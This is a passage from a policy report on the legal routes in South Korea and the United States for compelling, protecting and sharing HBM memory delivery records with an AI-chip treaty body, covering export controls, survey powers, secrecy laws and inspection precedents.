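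That defense would be much weaker for a voluntary declaration, and it might not prevent a lawsuit for breach of contract. If California law governs a contract between SK Hynix and an American customer, a court there would look at what the contract permits, and the usual exception for disclosures required by law might not cover a voluntary one. SK Hynix has long-term agreements with only 14 customers, so it could add explicit permission as it renews or amends them. But customers would gain little by agreeing unless their competitors had to accept the same clause.

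A customer list given to a treaty body would still be protected as a trade secret, provided the body kept it confidential. If the list became public, the owner could claim damages from whoever leaked it but could not make it secret again.

### What Seoul already receives

The Korean government already has part of the information a treaty body would need in the companies' export declarations. Customs officials could use these to list HBM exports by buyer, although they would first have to separate HBM from other memory. The list would leave out domestic sales and would not reliably show who designed the accelerators that use the HBM.

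Export licenses contain more detail. Under the Foreign Trade Act, a company needs a license to export "strategic items", which are goods and technology with possible military uses. Applications normally include the contract and a statement from the final user about what the goods are for. But Korea's list of strategic items largely follows international agreements such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has had no specific entry for HBM, so most HBM shipments probably leave South Korea without an individual Korean license. Some need American permission instead. The Asia Business Daily reports that Korean officials expected US rules to cover HBM made with American technology.

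The trade ministry could change this without a new statute by adding HBM to the list of strategic items. Every exporter would then have to apply for a permit, and the ministry would know the intended user of each shipment. The ministry could issue permits covering many shipments to the same approved customer and require quarterly reports of what the exporter actually delivered. This would give the government most of an HBM register within a year or so, but only for its own use.

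The government's existing power to survey companies under the Industrial Technology Act is much less useful. It lets the ministry demand data on how companies protect their technology, which is a poor legal basis for asking who bought their HBM. The fine for refusing or submitting false data is also small, at most 10 million won (about $7,000).

The Korean government could not simply forward its customs declarations to a treaty body. Customs officials must keep companies' data confidential, with limited exceptions. The Customs Act lets them exchange declaration data with other countries under customs agreements, for purposes such as collecting duties, prosecuting crimes and checking declarations. Counting AI chips for an international organization is not one of these purposes. A foreign customs service might receive the record of a suspicious shipment during an investigation, but that exception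 would not cover sending a treaty body every HBM declaration each quarter.

Officials who handle export permits also have to protect companies' business secrets. If a file contains industrial technology, the Industrial Technology Act also restricts the use of information from certain legal procedures for any other purpose. The government could publish national HBM export totals without company names, but each of the two Korean makers could still work out the other's exports by subtracting its own.

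| Step | Possible under current law? |
|---|---|
| Samsung or SK Hynix publishes its total HBM shipments | Yes |
| Either company names its customers to a treaty body | Yes, if its contracts allow it |
| The ministry decides whether a declaration form contains core technology | Yes |
| The ministry requires permits for all HBM exports | Yes, after changing the list of strategic items |
| Foreign auditors read detailed factory test logs | Possibly, with government approval and the company's consent |
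| The government sends customer-level customs data to a treaty body | No clear legal basis |
| The government forces companies to declare every HBM delivery to a treaty body | No, this needs a new legal duty |
| Foreign inspectors enter a factory against the company's wishes | No, this needs a new legal power |

A voluntary trial could therefore start under current law. Samsung and SK Hynix could each declare one quarter's deliveries to a few consenting customers, and a packaging plant could declare what it received. The trial would test whether the records matched, but it could not show whether the companies had left anything out.

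### How a treaty would become Korean law

Under Article 6 of South Korea's constitution, a properly concluded and published treaty has the same effect as domestic law. The president concludes treaties, but Article 60 requires the National Assembly's consent for some, including those that restrict sovereignty, concern important international organizations or deal with matters that normally need legislation. An HBM treaty with compulsory declarations and foreign inspectors would probably fall into all three categories.

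Consent requires a majority of the members present, and more than half of all members must attend. With 300 seats, 76 votes could in theory be enough if only 151 members attended. In practice, far more members would attend a vote on a treaty affecting the country's two largest chipmakers.

A treaty with this consent could change the technology-protection rules. The Industrial Technology Act does not apply where another statute provides otherwise, and a treaty of equal rank could arguably override it in the same way. In 1998, the Constitutional Court accepted that a properly concluded trade agreement could increase a criminal penalty.

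Relying on the treaty alone would still be unwise, because international agreements usually set obligations for governments and leave each government to decide how companies must comply. Samsung would need to know which office receives its declaration, when it is due and what happens if it is wrong. The constitution also allows the state to restrict people's rights only by law and only as far as necessary, so a statute that required stack counts would be easier to defend than one that required manufacturing methods, which aren't needed for the count.

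South Korea already has a law that makes companies report to the government for a treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention. The National Assembly passed it in 1996, before the country ratified the convention in April 1997, and later extended the law to biological weapons. Companies that handle listed chemicals must get a permit or report to the government, depending on the chemical. They must also keep records and accept international inspections, and can face penalties if they don't comply. The government uses their reports to prepare its national declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

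| Chemical weapons law | Possible equivalent for HBM |
|---|---|
| Lists the chemicals it covers | Defines HBM by its structure and performance |
| Requires permits for the most dangerous chemicals | Requires notice before each HBM shipment |
| Requires companies to report production and trade | Requires serial numbers, recipients and payers for every delivery |
| Admits OPCW inspectors | Admits treaty inspectors to factories and packaging plants |
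| Penalizes false reports and refused inspections | Sets fines as a share of HBM revenue |

HBM reporting should differ from chemical reporting most in who sees the reports. The ministry reads each chemical company's figures and adds them up, but the treaty body needs records of individual HBM deliveries. The law could keep customer names from the ministry by letting companies send these records directly to the treaty body, while the ministry received only totals and confirmation that each company had reported. This would be politically difficult, because South Korea would have to trust an international office with information its own trade minister could not read. Alternatively, the ministry could keep an encrypted copy and open it only during an investigation.

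South Korea's experience with the chemical treaty shows how hard it is to stay anonymous in a small group. The country is widely reported to have declared a chemical weapons stockpile, which it finished destroying in 2008. The OPCW referred to it only as "a State Party", but outsiders identified it anyway. Removing Samsung's and SK Hynix's names from published HBM figures would protect them even less.

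An implementing law would also have to amend several existing ones. It should exempt the required declarations from approval under both technology laws, allow customs officials to share matching records, and protect companies from customers' claims in Korean courts. It should add the treaty's rules to the whistleblower law and recognize the treaty body as a lawful recipient of reports. Each exemption should cover only the data the treaty requires, because someone could use a broad one as an excuse to send process secrets abroad.

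SK Hynix is building a plant in Indiana to package HBM. If it sends unfinished memory there, Korean customs will record the shipment but not the finished stacks or who receives them. The Korean law could require SK Hynix to declare deliveries by its foreign subsidiaries as well, since the parent company controls their records. But Korean officials would need permission from the United States to inspect the Indiana plant.

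## What can the United States compel, and with whom may it share?

The US government can already force Micron to disclose who bought its HBM and how many stacks each customer received. It has less power over Samsung and SK Hynix, which keep most of their records in South Korea. Some of this information could go to a treaty body, but a senior official would first have to decide that sharing it served the national interest or national defense. Congress would have to pass a new law to require regular declarations and allow visits by foreign inspectors, as it did for the chemical weapons and nuclear treaties.

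### Surveys that companies must answer

The broadest power to demand business records comes from the Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration threatened to use against chipmakers in 2021. Section 705 of the act (50 U.S.C. § 4555) lets the president require reports, inspect a company's books and premises, and question people under oath. The president may use these powers to administer the act, including to study whether American industry can support national defense.

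The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, carries out these studies by surveying companies. Several chipmakers left out customer names in 2021, which they could not do in a compulsory survey. Under the bureau's rules, a confidentiality agreement does not excuse a company from answering, and a company that gives totals when asked for specific figures has not complied. The bureau's notice in the Federal Register (2015) lists customers among the subjects a survey may cover and allows the bureau to question suppliers several transactions removed from the product it is studying.

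The bureau could therefore ask Micron to list every HBM delivery, with the quantity, payer, packaging plant and intended accelerator. If Micron refused, the bureau could issue a subpoena and then ask a federal court to enforce it. Willful refusal carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

Such surveys are fairly routine. In November 2026, the bureau and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing organizations on obstacles to 3D printing in the defense industry, according to Newsroom America.

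The bureau must define a survey's purpose in advance and check that no other authoritative source already has adequate data. A study of whether American AI companies and the military can get enough HBM would probably qualify. A survey whose real purpose was to fill in a treaty declaration would be easier for a company to challenge. In 2023, President Biden used the act to order AI developers to report large training runs and owners of large computing clusters to report their clusters. Critics argued that the act did not give him that power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had settled the question.

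The Defense Production Act may soon lapse. Congress first moved its expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). It then extended the act for as long as a temporary spending law lasts, until December 11 at the latest (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Section-by-Section*). A House bill that would extend the act to 2031 passed committee 41–0 in April, but the Senate had no matching bill by mid-August (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026).

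It is unclear whether the bureau could still send surveys if the act lapsed. The powers in section 705 are written to last for two years after a lapse, but section 705 is itself one of the sections that expire with the act. Congress has renewed the act many times, so a permanent lapse is unlikely, but a treaty that must work for decades should not depend on continued renewal.

### How far the power reaches into South Korea

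The bureau may excuse a company that has no physical presence in the United States. Neither Korean memory maker could use this exemption, because Samsung has chip factories in Texas and SK Hynix is building its packaging plant in Indiana.

A presence in the United States does not put every Korean record within reach, however. An American subsidiary might hold records only of its own sales. The parent company could argue that an American court has no authority over it, or that Korean law forbids disclosure. American courts can order a company to produce documents it controls abroad, but they weigh the other country's laws first. Samsung would probably have a stronger case for withholding test logs, which may contain protected technology, than a list of customers.

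Asking the buyers would be easier. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon are all American, and Epoch AI estimates that they used 90% of the world's HBM in 2025. Their purchase records should show how many stacks they or their partners bought from each memory maker. The bureau could survey them, along with Broadcom, and reconstruct most of Samsung's and SK Hynix's deliveries without requesting data from either company. The survey would still miss sales to Chinese companies and to smaller buyers.

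The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiry date, gives the government a separate set of powers. The U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement* lets the Commerce Department inspect the records of anyone subject to the act, issue subpoenas, and check goods before and after shipment. Companies generally have to keep records for five years on transactions the act covers.

These checks can take place abroad. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes a California company, ALX Solutions, that allegedly sent AI chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia and failed one of the bureau's checks in Singapore. But the act allows foreign investigations only if they are consistent with applicable law. American officers would therefore need South Korea's cooperation to inspect a factory there.

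### The HBM export controls

How much the export-control powers can reveal about HBM depends on which sales the rules cover. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) first restricted HBM as a separate product in December 2024. Exporters need a license to sell it to Macau, to any of 24 countries including China, or to companies headquartered in any of these places, wherever they take delivery. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains that officials review applications with a "presumption of denial", meaning they normally refuse them.

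The rule defines advanced HBM by its memory bandwidth density:

Memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area of the stack in square millimeters

The controls apply above a bandwidth density of 2 GB per second per square millimeter. A typical HBM2 stack, with a bandwidth of 256 GB per second and an area of about 92 square millimeters, has a density of 2.8. A faster HBM2E stack, with 460 GB per second and about 110 square millimeters, has a density of 4.2.

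CSIS gives the threshold as 3.3, but in the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations, that number is the limit for an exception. An exporter can sell HBM with a density below 3.3 without a license if the sale meets several conditions. The company that designed the accelerator must buy the memory directly, and the exporter must ship it directly to the packaging site. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*, the packaging site must also send the producer a written confirmation. The exception could therefore cover the HBM2 stack in the example but not the HBM2E stack, the type Chinese companies stockpiled before the controls.

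The controls also apply to HBM made outside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government claims authority over certain foreign goods made with American technology or equipment. CSIS points out that Samsung and SK Hynix use American equipment to make all their chips.

However, this authority depends on where the HBM is going. The American rules apply if Samsung sells stacks to a Chinese chip designer, but generally not if SK Hynix sends stacks to Taiwan for Nvidia accelerators that will end up in Texas. The export rules therefore give the bureau its clearest claim to Korean makers' records for sales to China, which should now be small, and a much weaker claim for most of the market.

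### What records the controls produce

| Record | HBM it covers | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| License application | HBM for restricted countries and companies | The Bureau of Industry and Security |
| Packaging site's confirmation | Older HBM sold under the exception | The memory maker |
| Export filing with code C71 | Older HBM leaving the United States under the exception | The US government |
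| Other compliance files | Sales subject to American rules | The exporter |

The code in the third row comes from a Census Bureau notice, *New BIS License Type C71*. Exporters enter the code in the government's electronic filing system when they use the HBM exception. The filings probably cover very few stacks, because the Korean companies ship mostly from South Korea and Micron makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan.

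Still, the exception could be a good model for a treaty declaration. It already requires exporters to identify the accelerator's designer and the packaging site, two of the most useful facts for counting chips, and requires written confirmation from the packaging site. A treaty would need the same details for all HBM, including the newest.

Later rules have mostly concerned processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) tightened the checks on companies that order advanced logic chips and added a requirement to report some of those orders. This shows that the bureau can require reports by regulation when the export-control act already covers the transaction.

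In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on exporting some finished chips to China. It now reviews license applications case by case if a chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB per second. Total processing performance is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance is about 15,800. Its memory bandwidth is 4,800 GB per second. The H200 therefore qualifies for case-by-case review, but the B200 does not because its bandwidth is about 8,000 GB per second.

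According to Morrison Foerster, the conditions for these licenses include customer screening, independent testing of the chips in the United States and limits on remote access to them. License files should therefore identify who will use the accelerators in China, which the memory makers' own records rarely show.

The bureau might be able to require much more reporting without Congress. It could require a license for HBM shipments to every country, then exempt any company that reported its deliveries each quarter. If the foreign direct product rule covered those shipments, Samsung and SK Hynix would have to report nearly all their HBM deliveries or apply for licenses.

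South Korea would have good reason to object if the United States regulated a Korean company's sales to Taiwan. The bureau tried worldwide controls on AI chips in January 2025 and withdrew them in May, partly out of concern for relations with partner countries. China might also distrust figures that the United States obtained by threatening to block sales. A Korean law carrying out the treaty would take longer to pass but would give the reports a much sounder basis.

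### Can officials pass the records on?

American secrecy laws are mostly meant to keep business information from the public and competitors. Congress did not write them with an AI treaty in mind, so how they would apply to one is partly open to interpretation.

The Export Control Reform Act bars the government from publicly releasing information it obtains through license applications, required reports and investigations, unless the Commerce Secretary decides that release is in the national interest. The same protection covers information that the government obtains or provides in connection with a treaty.

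The act doesn't specify whether this restriction covers confidential transfers to a foreign government or treaty body. Since it refers to "public disclosure", Commerce could argue that it may send a customer list to a treaty office that keeps the list secret. The Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act*, an opinion on an earlier export law, gives this argument some support. It concluded that Commerce could share certain information with federal law enforcement and intelligence agencies without first deciding that this was in the national interest. But those agencies, unlike a treaty body, have to obey American secrecy laws. A careful official would therefore ask the Secretary for a formal national-interest decision before sharing the list.

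The Defense Production Act is stricter. The government may not publish or disclose confidential survey answers unless the Under Secretary who heads the bureau decides that withholding them is contrary to the interest of national defense. Anyone who willfully breaks this rule can go to prison for up to a year. An administration that had joined an AI treaty for security reasons could probably justify sharing the answers. But if China were a member, the Under Secretary might have to argue that keeping Micron's customer list from an office with Chinese staff would harm American defense.

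The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' confidential business information unless the law authorizes it. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled that an agency's regulation can provide this authorization only if Congress gave the agency power to issue it. So Commerce could not just write a rule allowing itself to send HBM records abroad. A formal decision under the export-control act would probably be enough, since Congress provided for such decisions.

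Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act allows agencies to withhold confidential commercial information when members of the public request government records. HBM delivery records should qualify because the companies keep them secret. The exemption would help stop a journalist or competitor from obtaining a declaration, but it does not determine whether officials may give one to a treaty body.

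| Law | Does it allow disclosure to a foreign government or treaty body? |
|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | Probably, if the Commerce Secretary decides it is in the national interest |
| Defense Production Act | Only if withholding the information would be contrary to national defense |
| Trade Secrets Act | Only if another law authorizes it |
| Freedom of Information Act, Exemption 4 | It does not address the question |

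Even when these laws permit sharing, officials can choose whether to share. One administration could send HBM records to a treaty body every quarter, and the next could stop. The companies might also worry that Congress could make their records public. Under the export-control act, the chair or the most senior minority member of a relevant committee can demand the information, and the full committee can publish it if it decides that secrecy is against the national interest.

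### Import records in the Netlist case

Trade disputes offer another way to share business secrets with a few people. In *As Trump pushes chips onshore, Netlist's ITC memory bid could keep Samsung*, Hsiao (2026) reports that the US International Trade Commission has opened an investigation that could block imports of HBM and DDR5 server memory. Netlist, a small California company that owns memory patents, brought the case.

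In such cases, the judge normally issues a protective order that lets the other side's outside lawyers, but not its managers, read confidential records such as import quantities. Hsiao reports only that the investigation has begun, so the case is not yet evidence that anyone has obtained HBM import data this way.

If Netlist's lawyers did receive such data, they could normally use it only in the case and could not pass it to a treaty body. The data would also miss most loose HBM, which goes to packaging plants in Asia and reaches the United States inside finished accelerators. A treaty body could still use the method by letting a few approved auditors read the records and banning those auditors from working for memory makers or chip designers.

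### Two laws that let in foreign inspectors

Congress has twice passed laws that require American companies to report to the government and admit foreign inspectors under a treaty. A 1998 law carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a 2006 law carries out the American version of the IAEA's Additional Protocol. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls HBM exports, collects many of the company reports under both laws, so it already has experience with treaty declarations.

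The chemical weapons law resolves the uncertainty about sharing. The U.S. Code's *§ 6744. Confidentiality of information* protects companies' information from public requests but makes an explicit exception for the OPCW's Technical Secretariat, which carries out inspections. An HBM law could use almost the same wording, with the AI treaty's body in place of the Secretariat.

The law also bars inspectors from examining financial, pricing, personnel, research or sales data unless the convention requires it. It makes an exception for shipment data, which are very close to what an HBM count would need.

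Under both laws, the government first asks the owner to consent to an inspection. If the owner refuses, officials need a warrant, because the Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. An administrative warrant is enough for a routine chemical inspection, but a challenge inspection, which another country requests because it suspects cheating, requires a criminal warrant based on probable cause.

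Having to get a warrant could weaken surprise audits of HBM. If a packaging plant refused entry and officials took two days to get a warrant, the plant would have time to move undeclared stacks. The law could reduce this problem by letting officials seal the plant's HBM storage while they waited. It could also make advance consent to audits a condition of an export license, although a company might challenge that condition in court.

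Both laws also contain national security exceptions. The president can refuse a chemical inspection that may threaten national security, even though the convention gives members no such right. The American version of the Additional Protocol excludes activities of direct significance to national security. The IAEA accepts this because the United States is a recognized nuclear-weapon state, and the protocol mainly aims to stop other countries from building bombs.

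A similar exception would be much more damaging in an AI treaty, whose main purpose would be to limit the leading AI powers. If the United States could exclude military data centers, China would demand the same right, and either could hide a large cluster by calling it military. As a compromise, the treaty could exempt the location but still count the memory. Micron would declare every stack, including those for military use, and the treaty body would know how many had gone to exempt sites. The members could then agree on a limit for that number.

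Companies would also want compensation for leaks. The chemical weapons law lets them bring claims against the US government for certain harm caused by OPCW inspectors, and provides for sanctions on foreign people who disclose American business secrets. An HBM law could include both provisions. A company could then bring its claim against the government instead of having to sue an international organization that has legal immunity.

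Passing such laws can take years. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress passed the law to carry it out only in October 1998, and inspections of private companies began in 2000. The United States signed the Additional Protocol in 1998 and did not bring it into force until 2009. The MIRI draft gives countries 120 days to submit a register of their clusters. For the United States to meet a deadline like that, Congress would have to pass the reporting law before the treaty or together with it. The treaty would normally need two-thirds of the senators voting to approve it.

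### What would need a new law

The table assumes that the Defense Production Act remains in force.

| Data or access | Can the US compel it now? | Can the US share it with a treaty body now? | What needs a new law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron's HBM deliveries and customers | Yes, by survey | Only after a national defense decision | Regular declarations to a treaty body |
| Samsung's and SK Hynix's sales to restricted buyers | Yes in principle, though records in South Korea may be hard to obtain | Probably, after a national interest decision | Regular declarations, preferably under Korean law |
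| Samsung's and SK Hynix's other HBM sales | Partly, through their American subsidiaries and customers | Only after a national defense decision | A clear duty to report every delivery, preferably under Korean law |
| American chip designers' HBM purchases | Yes, by survey | Only after a national defense decision | Regular declarations to a treaty body |
| HBM license files | The government already has them | Probably, after a national interest decision | Automatic sharing |
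| Test logs at American factories | Yes, if a study needs them | Only after a national defense decision | Routine access for treaty auditors |
| Visits by foreign inspectors | No, unless the company agrees | Does not apply | A right of entry, with warrants if the owner refuses |
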